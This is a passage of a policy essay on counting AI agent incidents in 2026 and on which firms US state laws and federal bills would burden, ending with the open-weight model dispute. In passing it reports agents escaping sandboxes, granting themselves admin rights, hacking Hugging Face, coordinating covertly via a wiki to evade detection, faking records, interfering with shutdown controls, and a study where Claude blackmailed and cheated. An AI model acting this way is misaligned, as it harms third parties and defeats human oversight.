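Several organisations count AI incidents, and they get very different totals. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 cases involving autonomous agents between 2022 and October 2026, according to Mawson. These include deleted files and databases, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Cyera sells a product that guards against agents, so it has a reason to count generously.

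The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is far larger. Globaia puts it at more than 14,000 entries, but these cover AI of every kind, not only agents, and few could be called "rogue". The monitor separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could have. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) accordingly says that Kimi K3's escape did not qualify as an incident. The monitor also lists *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors*, an entry on a laboratory study in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned to blackmail and cheating under simulated pressure, with no real-world harm.

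AI writes the monitor's summaries, and those of the wiki case, a single episode in 2026, contain errors. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the events to spring 2024. Another entry from the same day, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection*, dates their start to May 2023. A third, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, combines them with the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who counted entries would find three incidents spread over four years.

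Incident counts also depend on who chooses to report. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* excludes tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as the blackmail study. One group of its entries consists of 21 incidents from Anthropic's published descriptions of its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have more entries because it publishes more, so the difference doesn't show that Claude misbehaves seven times as often. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. The AI Incident Database has a similar limit because, as the MIT AI Risk Repository warns its users, it relies on submissions.

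Even a perfect list of incidents would not show whether agents are becoming more dangerous, because we would also need to know how many agents were running, for how long, and with what access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database gains 10 cases in a year when people give agents a million tasks, and 30 the next year, when they give them ten million. The number of cases has tripled, but the rate has fallen from ten per million tasks to three. The AI Incident Database uses aviation as an example, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Airlines know how many miles their passengers travel, but no one publishes the equivalent for AI agents.

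More searching also explains part of the surge in recorded incidents in the second half of 2026. Anthropic found its intrusions because it went looking after the attack on Hugging Face, and the volunteers found the wiki in the same way. But METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan had already argued in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that existing incident reports were not sufficient for understanding what agents do, and that investigators needed structured information such as the prompts. The two cases from 2026 with a denominator show why such details matter. Anthropic's July search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The British institute found 10 in 122, or one in 12, a rate some 1,900 times higher. But Anthropic counted every run in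 which Claude might have reached the internet, even if it never did, while the institute had deliberately opened the connection and turned off some of the filters. Neither figure is an estimate of how agents will behave in ordinary office use.

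## Which firms the proposed rules would burden

Counting incidents doesn't tell us who would pay for rules against them. The capture reading makes two predictions about that. Such rules would cost start-ups relatively more than they cost OpenAI or Anthropic (step 4), and developers of open-weight models would be unable to obey some of them at all (step 5). We can test both predictions against the wording of three state laws and two bills in Congress:

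| Measure | Who has the full duties | Main duties | Highest fine | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Three advocacy groups; Anthropic |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | As in California, but with reports within 72 hours and a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Alex Bores, who sponsored it |
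| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The same | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | OpenAI, Anthropic and both parties |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Companies earning $500 million a year from a hosted AI system built with over $100 million of computing | Keep the ability to shut the system down; report incidents within 15 days | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Lieu, Moran and two advocacy groups |
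| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Companies over the 10²⁶ line that spend at least $1 billion on AI in three years | Framework, yearly audit, reports within 72 hours; outside verification for the very largest | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order | Three Republican and three Democratic sponsors |

None of these proposed rules would fully apply to a start-up with $5 million in revenue, the kind of company Erickson worried about when he compared audit costs.

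### The three state laws

The other rules mostly borrow their definitions from California's law. That law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. If a chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching that threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, far more than a company with a few million dollars could spend.

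Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses, and must tell the state about any critical safety incident. Developers must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

Developers with more than $500 million in revenue have heavier duties, and only they face the fines. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Every three months they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

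The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, none of which develops frontier models. The legislature also found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted the kind of framework the law requires. The law therefore placed little extra burden on Anthropic, so the company's endorsement is only weak evidence of sincerity. The endorsement also fits one explanation that Wei and colleagues heard, that a company may want the law to require what it already does. But because small companies are exempt, the law would mostly raise costs for large competitors that had done less.

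New York's original RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final text cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Legislators also replaced a definition of "large" developer based on computing power with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The lower fines help the biggest companies most, but the new definition helps developers that train large models and don't yet earn much, which are the companies a cartel would want to burden.

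The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to register and to pay for the office that supervises them.

Illinois went furthest, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. SB 315 passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses its own auditor and may restrict what the auditor copies or writes down. The audit covers whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework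 could pass.

A California State Assembly committee also proposed audits, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors would exist by then, but the final law left them out.

### What a revenue threshold does to a fixed cost

Much of the cost of a framework or an audit is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on small companies, as Erickson argued. A revenue threshold can reverse this. Suppose a duty costs every company $5 million a year:

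| Company's yearly revenue | Share of revenue if everyone must comply | Share with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 million | 10% | Nothing |

Without the threshold, the smallest company would pay 400 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant, but the threshold exempts it from paying anything. That exemption is a serious problem for step 4, at least as a criticism of the state laws.

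The threshold helps the company in the middle row much less, because that company still gives up 40 times the share of revenue that the giant does. It may also be a more dangerous rival to Anthropic than any start-up, because it already has customers. A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million suddenly owes the full $5 million.

Administrative charges could add to the burden. New York and Illinois divide their administrative costs among large developers "pro rata", but neither law specifies how to calculate the shares. If five companies split $10 million equally, each would pay $2 million, which is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 0.4 percent for one that takes in $500 million. If the state divided the costs in proportion to revenue instead, all five would pay the same percentage.

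### The two bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, relies less on revenue. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, all for developers above the 10²⁶ line:

- **Frontier developers** publish a report on each new model, including any assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.
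- **Large frontier developers** have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They also need a published framework, a yearly audit and a registration with the Commerce Department.
- **Very large frontier developers** have passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period. They must also hire a government-licensed verification organisation.

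Unlike the Illinois auditors, the verifiers would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate. They would do this at least every six months, by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

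A laboratory with rich investors and few customers could avoid the heavier duties in the state laws but not those in this bill. A company at the bottom of the large tier takes in about $17 million a year and spends about $333 million on AI. A duty that cost $5 million to meet would equal 30 percent of its revenue but only 1.5 percent of its AI spending. Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a company funded by investors can afford.

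Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that the bill is aimed at "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. That is accurate for its provisions on audits and verifiers. But unlike the state laws, the bill would also let the government fine frontier developers in the lowest tier up to $1 million a day. A company with $50 million in yearly revenue could be fined up to 2 percent of that revenue for each day it fails to publish a required report.

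The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower and would cover only companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earn at least $500 million a year from that system. Meta's advertising revenue would not count toward that threshold, whereas the state laws count all of a company's revenue. Covered companies would have to be able to stop the system running, cut off users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident.

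The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI took responsibility. The sponsors therefore had a draft before the incident became public, although they introduced the bill at the height of the news. Lieu has since justified it by citing hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). That would be an odd argument for a bill meant to protect closed models from open ones.

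### Anthropic's own draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They mainly objected that outside evaluators would need no licence, that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that the bill would override some state laws.

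The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would license verifiers only after they had shown their independence from the AI industry. Without a licensing requirement, more organisations could do the work, possibly at lower cost, but a company could also look for a lenient evaluator. Even careful evaluators have awkward ties to AI companies. METR, for example, accepted free use of OpenAI's models while investigating the company, which a licensing office would probably want to know.

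The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, without first going to court. Except on constitutional grounds, a company couldn't challenge the order in court until a final order replaced it. Anthropic's draft would make the government persuade a judge before it could block anything. This is a sensible check on an administration that might use safety as an excuse to punish a company. Anthropic had reason to want it, since the government had used export controls in June to make the company withdraw its best models. But a judge who doesn't understand the evidence may hesitate while a dangerous model keeps running.

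Anthropic had asked Congress in June not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). After the leak, Anthropic conceded that the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Anthropic's bill would be an odd way to crush its competitors, because allowing unlicensed evaluators and setting a high bar for government action would ease the burden on them too. The draft fits better with what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens a rule that the public needs. To support that charge, critics would have to show that the stricter bill is better for the public, and it is debatable whether officials should be able to act before a judge does.

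### How critics can answer the thresholds

Critics have four good replies to the claim that revenue thresholds protect small companies.

Legislators can lower the thresholds. In SB 53, California's lawmakers wrote that smaller companies' models might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation might then be needed. From January 2027, a state department will recommend changes to the definitions every year. The Kill Switch Act would go further by having the Secretary of Homeland Security redefine the covered companies and systems annually, with some regard for the burden on small businesses. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise the thresholds, so lowering them would take another act of Congress. New York's changes have so far favoured the companies.

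Falling computing prices can also change which companies a threshold covers. In the chip example, 10²⁶ calculations cost $139 million. If the price of computing halves, the same training run costs about $69 million. Its owner would still be a frontier developer under the state laws, but the run would no longer fall under the Kill Switch Act, which measures computing in dollars. As chips get cheaper, the state laws therefore reach poorer companies, while the Kill Switch Act reaches only bigger training runs. The $500 million revenue threshold limits the state laws' wider reach, but only for the heavier duties.

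Some developers of open-weight models, including Meta and Google, are above the thresholds. The state laws add up the revenue of a whole corporate group, so either company would have the full duties for any open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Both can easily afford audits, so the critics' point has to be about duties that a company can't meet by spending more.

An independent open-weight developer gives away its main product, so it may spend heavily and still earn less than $500 million. A revenue threshold at that level could exempt such a company, while the FRONTIER Act's spending test is more likely to cover it.

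**Customers may demand compliance from exempt firms.** A bank that buys AI software might ask every supplier for the paperwork that the law requires only from the largest. Airia (2026) predicts that the duties in Illinois's law will "flow downstream through contracts and procurement". Airia sells software for managing AI compliance, so it benefits if companies believe this. The effect is still plausible, and no revenue threshold can prevent it. The law adds to suppliers' burden only if the bank would not have asked for the same paperwork without it.

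**A federal law may replace stricter state laws.** The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that an earlier version turned the minimum set by the states into a maximum. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), his group welcomed the revision but still wanted major changes.

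As written, the FRONTIER Act is stricter than the state laws it would displace. It defines an incident more broadly and requires a judgement on whether safeguards are adequate. But if the technology later changed and Congress didn't act, states couldn't respond with their own laws. The June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, whereas the clause in the July bill has no end date.

Of the replies, preemption comes closest to the classic theory of capture, because a company that accepts moderate federal duties would get protection from the laws of fifty states in return. The FRONTIER Act would add a second protection by making the Secretary's emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model as an imminent catastrophic risk, which would apparently rule out using export controls for that purpose. But every developer above the 10²⁶ threshold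 would get both protections, including those that publish their weights.

### What an open-weight developer can and can't do

The state laws plainly allow open weights. They define deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify and copy, and their requirements on protecting weights from theft apply only to weights the developer hasn't released. The developer's position changes once people have downloaded the model:

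| Duty | Where it appears | Can an open-weight developer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | State laws, FRONTIER Act | Yes |
| Assess risks and publish a report before release | State laws, FRONTIER Act | Yes |
| Pass an audit of its own procedures | Illinois, FRONTIER Act | Yes |
| Report incidents | All five measures | Yes, if it learns of them |
| Suspend a dangerous user | Kill Switch Act | Only on its own service |
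| Stop the model running | Kill Switch Act, FRONTIER Act emergency orders | Only on its own computers |
| Monitor how people use the model | No general duty, though FRONTIER Act verifiers would assess risk monitoring | Not on other people's computers |
| Recall a released model | Amodei's proposal of June 2026 | No |

Moonshot could comply with the California law's incident-reporting rule because the 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. It would not break the law by failing to report something that happened unseen on a stranger's computer, though the public would lose that information.

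The Kill Switch Act is more ambiguous. A company that only publishes weights seems to fall outside it, but one that also runs a service, and earns enough from it, would have to keep the ability to "shut down such technology". The company could comply if that means shutting down its own service, but not if it means shutting down every copy of the weights in the world. The bill leaves this to the Secretary, who would have to consider how a developer makes its weights available, so step 5 would depend on a regulation that nobody has written yet.

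Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could generally release the weights of an existing model by publishing a new report on its risks. An emergency order would be harder to obey because, by default, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs (distillation). The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and worked with them to evade it. An open-weight developer could take down its download page and stop work on the next version, but thousands of independent users would keep their copies.

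The bill could also discourage open releases without forbidding them. A very large developer's verifier would have to decide whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. If users can remove those safeguards after downloading a model, a cautious verifier might advise against releasing the weights. The verifier would also have to weigh the benefits of open access, including any to researchers and defenders, so its advice might differ between models. This review would affect Meta or Google, but not a company with less than $5 billion in revenue over three years.

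The rules are a smaller concern for start-ups that build on someone else's open model. California and New York count only the computing that a company itself used, so retraining a downloaded model with little computing wouldn't make a start-up a frontier developer. The Illinois text and the FRONTIER Act are less clear about whether the original developer's computing also counts. That ambiguity could cause the kind of accidental harm Lambert worries about, and adding one sentence to each text would fix it.

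### Would the rules have covered the incidents of 2026?

Legislators wrote most of these rules with catastrophes in mind. In the state laws, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The incidents of 2026 mostly happened during tests and, as far as anyone knows, injured nobody:

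| Incident | State laws | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Only if it counts as deceiving the developer | Probably not, because it began in a test | Yes, if a temporary escape is "loss of control" |
| Intrusions by Anthropic's Claude models | Probably not | Probably not, for the same reason | Perhaps, on the same condition |
| UK government tests | Probably not, because the agent deceived a volunteer | Probably not | Perhaps |
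| Edits to the German wiki | Probably not | Probably not | Perhaps |
| Deletion of PocketOS's database | No | Perhaps, because it happened in ordinary use | Unclear |

One clause in the state laws might fit the July attack. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and METR found that agents had faked some of their records. But the agents were mainly trying to fool an imaginary scorer, so OpenAI could argue that the clause didn't apply. If OpenAI did send California a report, the public may never see it, because the law exempts such reports from public-records requests.

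OpenAI's own promises might have mattered more. SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, and Newton thought the July attack seemed to trigger OpenAI's promise to halt development. The state could therefore fine OpenAI if it broke that promise, but the maximum fine of $1 million is only 0.005 percent of $20 billion in revenue.

The Kill Switch Act might not cover the attack on Hugging Face by 700 AI agents, which its sponsors use to promote the bill. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", although the government could argue that the attack left the test when it reached Hugging Face's servers. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others and earns money from, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never sold. It might still apply to the agent that wiped a rental-software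 company's database.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer, because it would require a report within 72 hours of any loss of control, with or without injuries, and it covers models that a company uses only internally. But it doesn't define "loss of control", and nothing that happened in July would count under Gruetzemacher's strict definition.

OpenAI's staff discovered in early July that agents had given themselves administrator rights, and the company resumed testing on 7 July. If a broader reading of "loss of control" had covered that discovery, a report would have been due by 10 July at the latest, a day before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The report could have helped prevent the attack, but only if an official had read it and acted very quickly. OpenAI's staff also hadn't seen the danger, so they might not have thought they had anything to report.

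In August, Whitford observed in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (2026) that lawmakers still had to decide how to handle serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk. Moran's separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, might do so. It would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch*, 2026). An open-weight developer could comply as easily as Anthropic, because both know what happens in their own laboratories before a release. Companies that run the most dangerous tests would have the most to report.

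## The July 2026 fight over open-weight models

None of those laws and bills would ban open-weight models. But in July 2026 the Trump administration was weighing measures against Chinese models, which include most of the best open-weight ones. The charge of regulatory capture was most concrete that month, because critics could name the product officials might restrict and the companies that would gain.

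### Kimi K3 and the plans it revived

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July. It approached the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Demand was so high that Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions within three days, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which would let other companies run K3 on their own machines.

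On 23 July the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). So K3 became a serious commercial rival to Claude and ChatGPT before it was a comparable security threat.

US officials wanted to restrict Chinese models before K3 existed. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several plans from 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively bar Americans from accessing their models without a licence. It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. The National Security Agency considered issuing a warning about Chinese developers.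 The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all of these plans, but some of those officials had left by the time K3 appeared. The plans date from 2025, so the break-in at Hugging Face can't have prompted them.

### A prediction about fear and doubt

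On 17 July Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI plan and had just become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, posted a thread about K3 on X. He argued that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. In his view, investors won't pay billions of dollars to train a model if a free one of similar quality arrives a few months later. Ball thought the state would end up paying for AI instead, which he called "full AI communism". His argument was about money, not safety, and someone who wants AI to advance more slowly might welcome the drop in investment.

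Ball also guessed that the administration would realise it didn't need to ban Chinese models. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary of the thread, agencies could create enough fear, uncertainty and doubt that regulated companies would avoid them voluntarily. A bank, for example, might drop a Chinese model after an agency questioned its security, even though there was no rule against using it and therefore none to challenge in court.

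Sacks treated the post as a confession of regulatory capture and condemned the "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty as a competitive tool". Ball then clarified that he was not recommending "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). OpenAI said Ball had not been speaking for the company.

The post is weak evidence of a plan at OpenAI. Ball was predicting what the government would do, and a company with a secret lobbying strategy probably wouldn't publish it. But he described a realistic way for officials to help OpenAI without passing any rule. A person familiar with the government's discussions told Axios that something similar was already happening, through procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on American companies that used Chinese models.

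### The letter and its late signatories

On 24 July a group of technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories argued that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and protect customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought relying on a few closed models was dangerous too, because outsiders can't see how those models fail.

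OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first but did so over the following weekend. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic was not among them, and Sacks accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business.

Most of the signatories also had commercial interests at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia may come to rely on customers who run open models. Replit, which sells coding tools built on other companies' models, hoped that Chinese models would "apply some price pressure". Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have disliked the idea of officials deciding which models a company can offer. OpenAI had worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, a few weeks after the administration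 forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

Restrictions would not necessarily have made the closed-model companies richer. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains that if open models win, AI becomes more like a commodity, and OpenAI and Anthropic may have to accept lower margins just as they prepare to go public. But restricting open models could make AI more expensive and slow its adoption, which might also hurt their margins.

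OpenAI gave up very little by signing the letter, because the letter didn't commit anyone to release a model or to stop lobbying. Anthropic probably lost more by refusing. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes Anthropic as at odds with developers, policymakers and partners shortly before its share sale. That makes Anthropic's disagreement with the letter look genuine, but its motive could still have been commercial.

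### Amodei's three measures

Amodei answered the critics on 27 July in a post Anthropic published, speaking for both himself and the company. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities.

His greater fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. That danger didn't depend on whether developers published their models' weights, since the worst model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems. He thought open-weight models might be riskier in these ways, because developers can't easily monitor or safeguard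 them and can't withdraw them.

Amodei did not think a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would help with either danger, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He proposed three other measures:

1. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. Amodei argued that China makes too few chips of its own to overtake American developers without them.
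2. It should also act against industrial-scale distillation. Distilling a model takes much less computing than training one from scratch, so it partly makes up for a shortage of chips. He thought it could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it.
3. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He wanted to exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The testing would have to be global, and he thought China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

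Amodei did not say in the post what should happen to a model that failed. In June he had wanted the release of such a model "blocked or reversed", and nobody can reverse the release of open weights. So he opposed a ban on all open-weight models but supported a rule that could block the release of a particular one. Those positions are consistent, and the rule could also block a new version of Claude.

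Mike Masnick replied in Techdirt two days later that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. He mostly excused the chip controls, which are older than this dispute and don't target a business model. He objected much more strongly to the second measure, a crackdown on distillation. If testing can catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, he argued, a separate crackdown adds nothing to safety and only removes cheaper competitors. He also expected compulsory testing to become a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies could afford.

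Masnick's point about distillation answers Amodei's second fear well, but not his first. The Chinese army would be very unlikely to submit a secret model for testing, but obstructing distillation might delay that model. The crackdown on distillation would still protect Anthropic's prices, whatever its purpose.

His point about the cost of testing depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. Amodei's exemption is based on what a model can do, while the state laws reserve their heavier duties for companies with high revenue. Under Amodei's rule, a start-up with a weak model would be exempt, but a small company with a very good model would have to pay for the same tests as OpenAI.

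### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it to a competitor's model, sometimes through fake accounts and against the competitor's terms.

Anthropic had been complaining about this for months. In June it wrote to a US Senate committee accusing Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it had seen. In the week after K3's launch, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. He defended ordinary distillation but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table".

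The letter's signatories took almost the same position as Kratsios. They defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models were a legitimate concern that lawmakers should address with "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Amodei quoted that phrase with approval. The two sides disagreed less about the principle than about how much illicit distillation had taken place and how severely to punish it.

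Critics also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, since it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. Masnick agreed, though he would permit both practices because he sees training on books and training on another model's answers as forms of learning. Anthropic's past makes its complaint awkward but doesn't justify a rival opening thousands of fake accounts.

Several people doubted that distillation could explain K3. Masnick's contacts didn't see how Moonshot could have copied Fable 5 in time, because Anthropic had released it only recently and then had to take it offline for almost three weeks. Lawfare reports that Ball said K3's performance could not be "explained away by distillation". His opinion carries some weight because OpenAI was itself warning about the practice. Nathan Lambert also thought the effect of distillation was overstated. Brookings treats distillation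 as a real problem but argues that the narrow gap between K3 and the best American models points to real ability at the Chinese companies.

Later evidence suggests that distillation did help at least one Chinese developer. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. That explanation comes from one unnamed person. In the same month, Z.AI released a smaller model and said a new design lets it match models roughly three or four times its size, which supports the view that Chinese developers don't depend on copying alone.

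A White House official also alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan's *White House* (2026). Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that the government's allegations concerned fraudulent access and smuggled chips, not open weights. Moonshot could have done both even if it had kept its model closed.

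### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

Both companies publicly warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models and distillation. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted a "coherent national framework" for evaluating new models, and denied that Chinese progress was an argument against openness. The company did not explain how open models would fit into this framework.

Reports of private lobbying go further but rely mainly on anonymous sources. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies came to it every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. This is the most damaging claim but also the weakest, because it comes from one person, doesn't identify the companies, and could describe proposals from allies acting on their own.

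Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the dispute for The Wall Street Journal, was more cautious in a PBS interview with Bennett and Hudgins. When asked about executives who wanted the White House to restrict Chinese models, he replied that leaders at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had "sounded the alarm" and said they wanted a level playing field. A level playing field could mean equal safety tests for everyone, or the phrase could be a polite request for protection from a cheaper rival.

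The New York Times published the best-sourced account, which The Decoder summarises in *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Drawing on more than half a dozen current and former officials from government and industry, the newspaper reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security to push for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Five of its sources said the administration had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic may not have requested all of these measures. Some of the industry sources may also have worked for companies that opposed restrictions.

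The companies' denials are narrow. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke only about himself when he told Axios that he had not been involved in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. Amodei denied seeking a ban on open weights, but a company could truthfully deny that while lobbying for sanctions on Moonshot.

There is therefore good evidence that both companies wanted measures that would hold back Chinese competitors, and Anthropic said so openly. Nobody has established that either company asked for a ban on open-weight models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power, with security added on.

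### Do open weights make rogue agents more dangerous?

Amodei's second fear combines misuse, where a person wants the harm, with misalignment, which can produce a rogue agent. Open weights clearly make misuse harder to prevent. A user can retrain a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and its developer can't see what happens next. The effect on rogue agents is less obvious:

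| What could limit the harm | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping an agent during an incident | The user or the developer | Whoever runs the computers |
| Noticing the same fault among many users | The developer, if it looks | No one company can |
| Correcting a fault after release | The developer updates its service | Each user has to replace their copy |
| Keeping safeguards switched on | The developer decides | Each user decides |
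| Studying the model's inner workings | Only with the developer's help | Anyone with enough hardware |

A closed model has the advantage in the first four rows, but only if its developer uses it. The models involved were all closed, yet in July OpenAI had reduced the safeguards itself and was slow to recognise its own agents, and Anthropic took months to find some of its intrusions.

The record doesn't show that open models are safer, though. OpenAI and Anthropic were giving very capable models hacking tasks and had logs to search afterwards. If a small company's agent broke into a server while running on downloaded weights, investigators might never learn which model was responsible. The reported escape of Kimi K3 from a test environment also suggests that open models can have the same tendency to cheat.

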